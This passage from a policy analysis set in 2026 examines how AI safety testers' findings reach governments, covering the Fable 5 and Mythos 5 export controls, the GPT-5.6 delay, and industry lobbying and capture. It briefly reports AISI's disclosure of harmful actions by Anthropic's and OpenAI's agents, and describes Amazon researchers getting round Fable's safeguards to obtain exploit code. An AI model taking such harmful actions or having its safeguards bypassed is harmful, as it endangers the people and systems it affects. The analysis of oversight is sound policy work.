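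Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, supported the disclosure. He told The Indian Express that finding new behavior "and sharing our findings" was exactly what AISI was for. He also stressed that the actions had failed, that AISI had stopped them quickly and that the public could not use the versions AISI had tested. His account was more reassuring than the one AISI had already published, which referred to "sustained, potentially harmful activity".

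The Associated Press found that the American center kept a low profile in 2026 even as companies disclosed their models' part in cyberattacks. In Britain, by contrast, a government tester publicly named two American developers within about a week.

The companies AISI criticized were all foreign, however. Besides Anthropic and OpenAI, they included Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3. In July AISI also published test results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A skeptic could argue that both governments let their testers name foreign companies, and that more of the leading AI companies are foreign to Britain.

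This objection is only partly right, because Britain also wants to partner with American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and attract their investment. A harsh report about either company could hurt those efforts, whereas a harsh report about a Chinese model mostly helps the American government's competitiveness goals. AISI's disclosure is therefore better evidence of independence than the center's reports on Chinese models.

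Publishing the result probably did Britain little harm. Anthropic thanked AISI for its leadership on the incident, OpenAI published its own account, and neither company appears to have had a British launch or investment that depended on the result. The episode shows that AISI could publish bad news about companies the government wanted to please, at least when those companies did not object.

An unfavorable report about Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but based in London, would be much stronger evidence of AISI's independence. One about Ineffable Intelligence, in which the state has invested, would be stronger still. AISI tested seven frontier models in the summer, and Mint identifies only the two that misbehaved, so a DeepMind model may have been tested and done well. AISI has no legal duty to publish, so it would have to decide whether to release a bad result about either company,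 and ministers could object first.

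## How findings are filtered on the way to a decision

An unpublished finding can still have an effect if it reaches the people who decide what happens to a model. Testers rarely brief those people themselves. They report to the unit's director, who briefs a department, whose officials brief a minister or president, and everyone along the way chooses what to leave out. Filtering is the loss or change of information along this route. It happens partly because busy people shorten what they pass on. An adviser may also want a different decision from the one the listener would make, so the adviser slants the report and the listener discounts it.

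### Loss through layers

Two American economists, Gordon Tullock in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) and Anthony Downs in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), argued that a long chain of command loses information even if everyone in it is honest. An official who gets ten pages from each of five subordinates cannot send all fifty upward. Suppose each official passes on a share p of what matters in the material he receives. After n officials, the share that arrives is p to the power n:

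- If six officials each pass on half, 0.5⁶ = 0.016 arrives, or about 1.6%.
- If five officials each pass on 90%, 0.9⁵ = 0.59 arrives, or about 59%.

Removing one of the six officials raises the share that arrives only to about 3%. Keeping all six but having each pass on 90% raises it to 53%, so in this example more careful officials help far more than a shorter chain.

The model's main weakness is that it treats information as a quantity that can only shrink as it is passed along. An official who cuts 39 pages of a 40-page report on Calder, the invented developer, but keeps the line "safeguards failed in 18 of 20 attempts" has removed almost nothing important. Officials can also add things, such as a reassuring adjective or a mistake. And the model has only one chain, whereas leaders often hear the same news from several people. If two independent chains each have a 59% chance of delivering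 a particular fact, the chance that at least one does is 83%.

The model also assumes that reassuring and alarming findings are equally likely to be passed on. Suppose instead that findings pass through three officials responsible for growth, each of whom in turn passes on 90% of the reassuring ones and 50% of the alarming ones. The minister then receives about 73% of the reassuring findings and 12.5% of the alarming ones. None of the officials has suppressed a report, and each could defend his summary, but the minister believes the AI models are much safer than the testers do.

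### An adviser who wants more than the minister

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied what an adviser can credibly tell a decision-maker who knows that they disagree. In their standard example, the adviser learns how severe a risk is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The decision-maker, here a minister, doesn't know the severity and chooses how strongly to intervene. He wants the strength of the intervention to equal the severity of the risk, while the adviser wants it stronger by an amount b. Both know b, and both mind large errors much more than small ones. The adviser can say anything, and the minister can't check it.

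Exact reports aren't credible in this situation. With b = 0.05 and a true severity of 0.50, the adviser wants an intervention of 0.55, so he would report 0.55 if the minister believed every number. The minister expects this and discounts the number, which gives the adviser a reason to exaggerate more. Vague reports work better because, with only a few broad categories, exaggerating means moving up a whole category, and the response might then be much stronger than even the adviser wants.

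Crawford and Sobel proved that there can be at most N distinct credible messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. When b is 0.05, this expression equals 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the maximum is three. The minister responds to each message by choosing the midpoint of the range it covers.

| Message | Severity it covers | Minister's response |
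|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Moderate | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Grave | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The cut-offs fall where the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. At a severity of 0.13 he wants a response of 0.18, which is halfway between 0.07 and 0.30, so he doesn't care which of the two messages he sends. The ranges have to widen toward the top because he always wants a slightly stronger response than the severity warrants, and only a large jump in the response deters him from exaggerating. The gravest warnings are therefore the least precise. A minister who hears "grave" responds with 0.73 whether the true severity is 0.5 or 1, overreacting in the first case and underreacting in the second.

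If b reaches 0.25, even two messages fail the condition, since 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.25 equals 1. The minister then learns nothing from the adviser and responds to every risk as if it were average.

Competitiveness goals can increase b without anyone changing the report. Suppose Calder's testers and the minister start out 0.05 apart. The state then buys shares in Calder and the prime minister agrees to speak at the launch, so the minister now wants every intervention to be 0.2 weaker. The gap grows to 0.25, and the adviser goes from three credible messages to none, even though nobody has threatened him and he knows as much as before.

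The same reasoning applies in reverse to an official who wants a weaker intervention than the minister does. With a gap of 0.05, the cut-offs move to 0.53 and 0.87, so the reassuring message covers the widest range of severity. If a growth official tells the minister that a model is fine, the minister learns only that the severity is somewhere in roughly the lower half of the scale.

A minister could remove the difference in views by appointing an adviser who agrees with him. That adviser would speak frankly but might also choose gentler tests, leaving the minister with an honest account of a weaker investigation. Real advisers also have reputations to protect, which makes them more truthful than advisers in the model.

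### Why evidence that a minister can check is different

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom considered a seller who can withhold evidence about his product but can't forge it. A buyer who knows that the evidence exists will take silence as a sign of poor quality. The seller with the best product therefore shows his evidence. The seller with the second-best product then has to show his too, or buyers will lump him in with the rest, and so on down to the worst.

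An adviser with test logs is in a similar position. If an adviser who wants a strong intervention shows no log, the minister can assume he found nothing serious, so any adviser who has found something serious has a reason to show the log. The size of b no longer matters, because the minister is relying on the log rather than the adviser's word. Another team can check Calder's 18 failures in 20 attempts by running the same prompts again, but it can't check the word "severe" that way.

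This works only if the minister knows that a test took place and has people with the skill and time to read the log. It also fails if an official in between withholds the log. All of these conditions mattered in Washington in June 2026.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

The administration restricted two Anthropic models that month, reopened them and delayed an OpenAI model. Much of what the public knows comes from interested parties. Three days after the restriction, Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that nearly the whole record was secondhand.

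Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted partners could use it, to find and repair software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in total helping to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities at once. The US center also seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, as Transformer reported.

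The warning that the White House acted on came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got round Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did so the same day. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House then asked the NSA to check, and the agency concluded that a user could strip away the safeguards.

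The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Soon after five o'clock, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality, so by ten that evening it had switched both models off for everyone.

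Lutnick signed the order, but others seem to have shaped it. Transformer, summarizing Politico, names seven officials involved in the discussions: Bessent, Lutnick, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, the head of export controls at Commerce, and three White House aides. None of them worked for the center. Its director, Chris Fall, had reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but according to Transformer, the center's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

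Officials and Anthropic disagree about why the administration issued the order. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's reaction to the warning. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's former AI czar, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act and that the administration had issued the order reluctantly. But a source close to Anthropic denied any refusal in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and the company said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a single source for another motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. These explanations are compatible, and bad relations probably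 gave each of them more weight.

### What got lost on the way

On the formal route, the center's findings had to pass through four people to reach the president: Fall, then the head of NIST, then Lutnick, then Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. If each had passed on 90% of the important findings, about 66% would have arrived. So the layers alone don't explain why the center had so little influence. Amazon's researchers also had managers above them, but their finding traveled quickly because Jassy could speak to Bessent, the treasury secretary, that afternoon, and because Bessent was already worried about what Mythos might do to banks.

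Even on this short route, part of Jassy's warning had no visible effect that week. He told Bessent about the flaw in Fable, but he also stressed that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models worried him, including those of other companies. The order a day later concerned one company. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that an administration official then said they did not regard other models as national security threats. Bessent may have passed on the wider warning and his colleagues may have rejected it.

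The meaning of the test result also seems to have changed. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, thought the government's reaction was far out of proportion to it. She saw mostly questions that a normal defender would ask. However, Anthropic had chosen to show her the report and had a strong interest in playing down what Amazon had found.

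The government has a good argument for intervening. *AISN #75*, the newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, points out that Anthropic itself thought the version without safeguards too dangerous to release to the public. If people could easily get around Fable's safeguards, the company's own reasoning would justify intervention. The NSA confirmed that the safeguards could fail, but officials still needed to know whether this bypass gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Comparing models is one of the federal center's main skills, and its testers might have answered that question in a day or two.

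The dispute resembles Crawford and Sobel's model in one respect, the vagueness of the message. "Jailbreak" covers everything from a trick that gets one harmless answer to a method that unlocks a whole class of attacks, so an official who hears the word learns little about severity, like the minister who hears "grave". Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could discover them. Such a scale would make severity easier to check, although Anthropic is drafting it with other companies whose models it would apply to.

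The advisers' known interests also affected how far officials believed them. Jassy was credible because a scandal at Anthropic could cost Amazon money, although Amazon also does business with Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic said the flaw was minor, as any company would. The NSA had an interest too, since it had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. An agency that wants controls is a poor choice as the only judge of the evidence for them, even if its staff are honest.

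Checkable evidence could have helped, but nobody had time to use it. In a statement on the evening of the order, Anthropic said that the government had offered only verbal evidence and that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic's argument that other models did the same could be tested, but no official could have repeated the comparison in 90 minutes.

### How the models came back

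The center took a larger part in the reopening. On Monday 15 June, Fall began technical meetings with Anthropic's staff and administration officials. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Cairncross was holding his own technical meetings, and that he and Bessent had fallen out. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross had shown too little urgency.

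According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, argued for terms friendlier to the industry. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. The center tested both the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

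Since officials had told the center to stop publishing, its favorable verdict on the safeguards reached the public through Anthropic. The verdict covered the original safeguards as well as the improved ones, so its timing matters. If the center had told its superiors before 12 June that Fable's safeguards were strong, they ignored a reassuring finding and acted against a leading American company. That would be the opposite of the filtering we would expect from competitiveness goals. If the center reached its view only afterwards, officials may have looked for a technical reason to reopen models that they already wanted back on the market. A dated memo from the center would show which happened.

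Competitiveness did come up when the controls ended. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" and to strengthen America's leadership in AI, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. This doesn't mean the center's tests were wrong, but the secretary, Bessent and Wiles all now had reasons to welcome its finding, so it could reach a decision without anyone pushing for it.

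### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the administration since before the order against Anthropic, and the White House had seen a preview of its capabilities. In late June two White House offices, Cairncross's and the science office under Michael Kratsios, asked the company to give the model only to government-approved partners. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

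OpenAI complied. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), it described the limited release as part of its ongoing engagement with the government. About 20 partners got access at first. Altman told his staff that the government was approving them "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

This time the center did much of the testing. Mitchell reported on 8 July that it had run the additional tests before the wide release, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. This report qualifies Transformer's judgment that the center was only peripherally involved. The center may have had little say in the request to delay but much more in the decision to end the delay. Cairncross and Kratsios, who made the request, were also the two officials Lutnick had reportedly invited to help manage the center. Its findings could therefore have reached them through few intermediaries,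 but whether they did is unknown.

The model went on general sale on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited release. Altman said in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities impressive. He did not say which changes came from the center's tests. A source told Mitchell that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, but a White House official replied that no such permission was "required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release a model. The official is right about the law, but Altman had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models in one evening, and it would have been rash for him to treat a request as optional.

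### Acting against commercial interests

All the restrictions cost American companies money. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and had filed to sell shares to the public when the order came. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) warned that the controls could damage the finances of the entire American industry, because the companies' valuations depend on selling their best models worldwide. Sacks objected openly but lost the argument, at least for a few weeks. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he recalled that Trump had declared a global race a year earlier and chosen innovation as the way to win it. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote.

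The administration's dislike of Anthropic can explain some of this, but not the delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, since Altman had sat beside Trump at a summit only days earlier. OpenAI did get gentler treatment. It received a request before its launch, while Anthropic had received an ultimatum after launching. Favoritism is only one possible reason for the difference, because OpenAI had also briefed officials in advance and its model was not yet in public use.

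These decisions are therefore good evidence that the executive will sometimes put security ahead of sales, but weaker evidence that it will put security ahead of competitiveness goals in general, because those goals include a lead over China. An official who feared that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, and might copy it, could support the export controls to protect that lead. Sacks and his opponents may have shared this aim and disagreed about whether wide sales or tight control would serve it.

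The decisions also do not show that the American testers can get officials to listen to them. Without Jassy's call, the center would have had to go through its own superiors to raise the concern over Fable, and their other responsibilities would then have mattered more.

### The British route

British findings can reach the head of government through fewer stages. AISI's directors can write to the prime minister themselves, so they are the only people between him and the testers. A report that goes through Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, passes through one more stage, and he is also responsible for growth.

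Findings about cyberattacks can also go to the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps British organizations defend their networks. Transformer describes the centre as a partner of AISI. Its specialists can read test logs that a minister would struggle to understand, and promoting the AI industry is not part of their job. If they reach the same conclusion as AISI and report it separately, the minister has two sources to compare.

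The two countries' intelligence agencies also got access to Anthropic's earlier Mythos model in different ways. In April 2026 Mitchell reported that the NSA was using the model despite the administration's ban on Anthropic's products, and that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access through AISI. The British agencies had a practical reason to stay close to the testers. The NSA appears to have had its own access, and in June the White House could ask it for a judgment without involving the center.

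AISI wrote to Andy Burnham in November, and within days he created a new cabinet committee on AI. This is a documented case in which AISI's advice seems to have changed a decision. Burnham had also been talking to the heads of AI companies, so the decision can't be attributed to the letter alone. Those conversations may have made AISI's warning more believable, since a company that admits to risks in its own products is speaking against its commercial interest.

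But a cabinet committee doesn't cause any company to lose sales. The Americans stopped the release of particular models based on evidence that outsiders still can't examine. Burnham's decision was much milder, but AISI's letter is public, so anyone can compare what AISI told him with what he did.

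## Lobbying and reliance on the companies being tested

In June 2026 a conversation between Amazon's chief executive and the treasury secretary helped take two Anthropic models off the market within about a day, while the US center's tests had little influence on the decision. Companies can also influence the testers themselves. Suppose Calder, the invented British developer, dislikes the finding that its safeguards failed in 18 of 20 attempts. Its managers could lobby the unit directly by phoning AISI's director to argue that the prompts were unrealistic, or they could phone the minister and warn that a harsh report would lead to job losses. Even if they phoned nobody, the director might soften the report because he needs an early copy of Calder's next model, and an investigator would find no call or meeting as evidence of the company's influence.

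Depending on the companies being tested is different from having a competitiveness goal. A director who needs access to Calder's next model has a reason to be lenient even if ministers don't care whether British firms succeed, so his leniency alone wouldn't fail the counterfactual test. Competitiveness matters once a company threatens to refuse access. A government that only wanted good tests would back its testers, but one that also wants the company's investment may tell them to be more accommodating.

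### What testers need from the companies

By May 2026 the US center had voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) accepts that the center's security tests may be rigorous but argues that they "are not independent of industry influence". She cites the voluntary agreements and the center's role as the industry's main contact in government. She gives no example of a company softening a result, so her argument shows only that companies have an opportunity for influence.

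A company can weaken a test by withholding some of what the testers need, without ending its agreement and while still saying that it cooperates.

| What the company withholds | What the testers lose | What the company probably loses |
|---|---|---|
| The model, until release day | The chance to get a flaw fixed before attackers find it | Free testing by specialists who know state secrets about weapons and attacks |
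| The version without safeguards | A measure of the model's full capabilities | Little, since it can still say that the government tested the model |
| Time or computing power | Long tests, such as simulated attacks on a network | Little, and it may be able to launch earlier |
| Details of training and safeguards | Knowledge of where to look for weaknesses | Some useful advice on repairs |

Partial refusals therefore do a company the least harm, and are hard for outsiders to notice. A reader who learns that AISI "tested" a model can't tell how much time and access the testers had.

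Refusing outright would harm a company more. Rivals could advertise their own government tests, and officials would ask what the company was hiding. American developers also have to consider the export controls on Anthropic's models. Cooperating with the testers didn't prevent the controls, but the center's favorable view of the safeguards was useful when the government wanted to lift them.

A wish to help American firms sell their products could explain the imbalance in the center's publications, but so could the center's dependence on those firms for access to their models. A developer has much less to withhold once it has published a model's weights. The center could test DeepSeek's models without the company's cooperation, so it risked little by describing their flaws in detail. After a similar report on an American company's closed model, the center could lose early access to the next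 one. A detailed, critical report on an open-weight model from an American company that supplies the center with nothing else would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Testers also rely on AI companies for computing power. According to Hatheway, nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned. Testers usually have to run a closed model on its developer's machines, where the developer can limit their use and may be able to see what they ask. Independent organizations face the same problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, accepts computing credits from the labs it works with, although it publishes its findings.

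Companies also know things that no test will reveal, such as what data they used in training and which failures they saw along the way. They may share this information only in confidence. A unit that agrees understands the model better but can tell the public less. Agreeing is often sensible because refusing would weaken the unit's tests, but the secrecy mostly disadvantages readers outside government.

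The testers often come from the companies, because few other places train them. According to Hatheway, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, which pays more than universities can. A tester who has just left a company may know which of its safety claims to distrust, but may also have friends or shares there. Testers who hope to work for a company next year have a reason to avoid criticizing it, and that reason grows stronger as their government contracts run out. A company background can also count against a tester. The White House removed Collin Burns, apparently because he had worked for Anthropic.

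### Research on capture

Capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for it: the policy outcome goes against the public interest, and industry influence brought it about. Both are required, so successful lobbying for a policy that serves the public interest isn't capture.

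The researchers interviewed 17 experts in January and February of that year, asking which channels of industry influence mattered most in American AI policy. Two were a current and a former congressional staffer, five were academics and researchers, and ten came from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of those ten worked on European or British policy. None of the experts worked for a developer of general AI models at the time.

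| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Shaping which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influence through academics and think tanks |
| Information management | 9 | Choosing what to disclose and what to keep back |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Deference to the industry's prestige |
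| Media capture | 7 | Influence through the press |

Agenda-setting matters most for the question of competitiveness. One expert said that companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States can win an "AI arms race" with China. If such arguments persuaded ministers, part of the government's competitiveness goal came from the industry. A unit could then serve the companies by following its government's strategy, without any company approaching it. But ministers also have their own reasons to want growth and military strength, and nobody can say how much the companies influenced that goal.

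Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured. They were more worried about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that large companies might use to shut out competitors. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition.

Interviews are a good way to learn about conduct that leaves few public records. One interviewee said, for instance, that elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing would look like a snub. But agenda-setting's score of 15 out of 17 shows that experts considered it important, and doesn't measure how often companies tried it or how often it worked. Wei and colleagues showed the interviewees a list of possible channels, which probably reminded them of some they would otherwise have left out. The sample was small, and the researchers chose it partly for convenience. Company staff might have described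 the same meetings quite differently.

The interviews are also dated, because they took place when the American institute had barely opened. None of the experts interviewed thought that companies were trying to shape AI oversight institutions for their own benefit. By June 2026 OpenAI was openly campaigning over which federal agency should test its models, though this does not show that it had captured any agency.

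Newer work covers more cases but relies on news reports. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and counts 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Companies or officials most often justified these instances by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, an argument that appeared in 16 articles.

Birhane and colleagues' choice of articles strongly affected their results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a collection that researchers had shared among themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 from Reuters. Labeling the articles also required much interpretation. Two people read each article separately and at first agreed completely on only 21 of the 100, then settled their differences in discussion. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs, but they still urge policymakers to treat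 it as an emergency, which is a stronger conclusion than a count of news stories can support.

The same study found ten cases of people moving between public office and companies: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, two American and two British, the official still had a stake in a company while in office. These cases come from government in general, not the testing units. Wei and colleagues' experts disagreed about whether such moves already mattered in AI policy. Some expected them to increase once rules were in force. One compared AI to nuclear power in the 1950s, because nearly all credible experts had ties to the industry or would want a job in it later.

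There are also theoretical reasons to expect capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that it is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and media companies, could also press a central regulator for rules that hold AI back. Both sides have less reason to capture an evaluator that can't forbid anything, but such an evaluator also has less to bargain with when it needs access.

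### What the lobbying records show

American law requires companies to report their spending on federal lobbying. The table gives the latest available figure for each company. The figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), Meta's from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), Google's and Microsoft's from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and Amazon's from Quartz (2026).

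| Company | Federal lobbying in one quarter | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | July–September |
| Amazon | $4.36 million | April–June |
| Google | $3.57 million | April–June |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | April–June |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | July–September |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | July–September |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | July–September |

The figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI were all company records. They add up to $5.79 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives a total of about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, which also prevent exact comparisons between them. By POGO's count, the three spent 61% more than in the same quarter of 2025.

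Meta spent $11.9 million on lobbying from April to September, more than the $10 million that Congress gives the US center for a year. Much of Meta's spending had nothing to do with testing, since large technology companies lobby on many subjects. Lobbying budgets are small next to campaign money. Quartz reports that the AI industry had committed at least $265 million through super PACs, political funds that can spend without limit on elections.

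OpenAI's filing is the most relevant to the testers. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), the company lobbied on cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and on AI safety oversight, and it contacted the White House and the Commerce Department, among others. OpenAI therefore lobbied the center's parent department about subjects close to the center's work. This doesn't establish whether its lobbyists spoke to the center itself, to Howard Lutnick's office or to the officials who control exports. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that a declared expense doesn't prove that a decision changed, and that a listed subject doesn't reveal which side the company took.

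British government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organizations, usually with the date and a few words on the purpose. These lists can show that a minister met a company shortly before a decision, but not what the company asked for. Britain has no equivalent of the American reports on lobbying spending, and its register of lobbyists covers only consultants who lobby for clients, not a company's own staff. If Calder's chief executive met the minister in the week of the launch, the entry might read "to discuss AI", whether they talked about the speech, the state's shares or the failed safeguards.

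### Britain's agreements with the companies

In February 2025 the British government announced an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release as AISI's new name. The Sovereign AI unit, a team in DSIT, had negotiated the agreement. The two sides would share ideas on using AI in public services and on scientific breakthroughs, and Anthropic would explore how its assistant, Claude, could help government agencies. DSIT also said it would seek similar agreements with other leading companies to raise productivity and growth.

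The promises about testing were much vaguer. The announcement refers to a "continued focus" on responsible development, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would keep working closely with AISI to evaluate AI capabilities. Neither statement gives AISI a set number of days to test a model before release or promises it a version without safeguards. Any such terms would be in AISI's own arrangements with the company.

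Agreements with OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind that December combined growth and safety more explicitly. The OpenAI agreement covers public services, infrastructure investment and a program for sharing technical information with AISI. The Google DeepMind agreement covers scientific projects, including an automated laboratory, and joint safety research. None of the three is legally binding. OpenAI later withdrew from its planned British campus, which shows how little power the government has over a company that changes its mind about investing.

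In the Anthropic case, the Sovereign AI unit made the deal and AISI ran the tests, but both belonged to DSIT and answered to Peter Kyle as technology secretary. Having separate teams keeps a negotiator from editing a test report, though the minister can still think about both the deal and the tests. Jade Leung later worked on testing and growth at the same time.

The agreements mean that the government wants several things from the same company: early models for its testers, software for its public services and, at least from OpenAI, investment. A company can link these without making a threat. If AISI publishes a harsh result in March and the company then takes longer to answer emails about a new laboratory, officials will suspect a connection. So far the best evidence against such an effect is AISI's disclosure of the harmful actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026.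 AISI named both companies even though they had agreements with the government.

### Why OpenAI wants a stronger tester

OpenAI's position on government testing changed between 2025 and 2026. In March 2025 it offered to accept voluntary government testing of its models, perhaps at a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, as Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reported. In exchange it wanted protection from state laws on frontier model security, and it firmly opposed mandatory tests.

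On 2 June 2026, in the same week as Donald Trump's order on frontier models, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The company now wanted the law to require the center to evaluate the most capable models before their release. But the center would have no authority to approve or block a release, according to longform.social's account of the proposal. In *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*, OpenAI also asked for permanent authorization and funding for the center and more freedom in hiring. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, praised the center's sophisticated testing and its relationships with leading companies, according to the Hindustan Times.

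Others in and around the industry pushed the opposite way. White House AI advisers, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who opposed what it considered misguided regulation. Wei and colleagues report that many elected officials took this as opposition to any rules for general AI. OpenAI had ties to both sides. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped to form a super PAC for "industry-friendly policies", according to Birhane and colleagues. A minister who consults the industry may therefore hear requests for both more testing and less.

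A company might want a strong national tester for commercial reasons, such as avoiding a different set of rules in every state. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues for a single national system and says that testing frontier models takes expertise and access that no state could fully replicate. This is largely true of tests that need classified information, but state laws can impose other duties, such as disclosure, that a federal tester wouldn't automatically replace.

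Another reason to prefer the center is to keep security agencies from leading. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's preference for civilian scientists with the White House's choice of the NSA. An intelligence agency has secret information and powerful allies, and if it objects to a model, the company may never see the evidence. The center shares its results with developers. People with no stake in OpenAI's profits can also prefer the center. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, a commentary on the proposal, strongly supports giving it responsibility and avoiding a concentration of power in the NSA.

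Mandatory tests would also bind OpenAI's rivals. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues suspected that large companies might want their existing practices written into law, since they would pay little extra while competitors had to catch up. OpenAI had worked with the center since 2024, so it already knew the procedure.

Transformer reports that in March 2025 Google suggested other countries accept tests by a developer's home government, with the slogan "test once, run everywhere". Under this arrangement, a favorable result from the center would help open foreign markets to an American model. The US government would have a stronger commercial stake in that result, and foreign buyers would depend on the center's willingness to report unfavorable results about American models. The center would also have a reason to be strict, because other governments would stop accepting its results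 if it passed a dangerous model.

These motives don't make the proposal a bad one, since a center with permanent funding and its own experts would depend less on the companies. But the order in which Congress adopted the parts would matter a great deal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup* objects that OpenAI presents the proposal as a list of obligations when it is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites. If Congress overrode the state laws at once and took three years to build up the center, the companies would get relief from those laws long before the public got the tests.

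The proposal would give the center better access to companies' models than it has now, but it would not require anyone to act on the findings. A company could still release a model that did badly. OpenAI's intentions would be clearer if it said whether the center should be allowed to publish a harsh result without the company's consent.

### The White House accord

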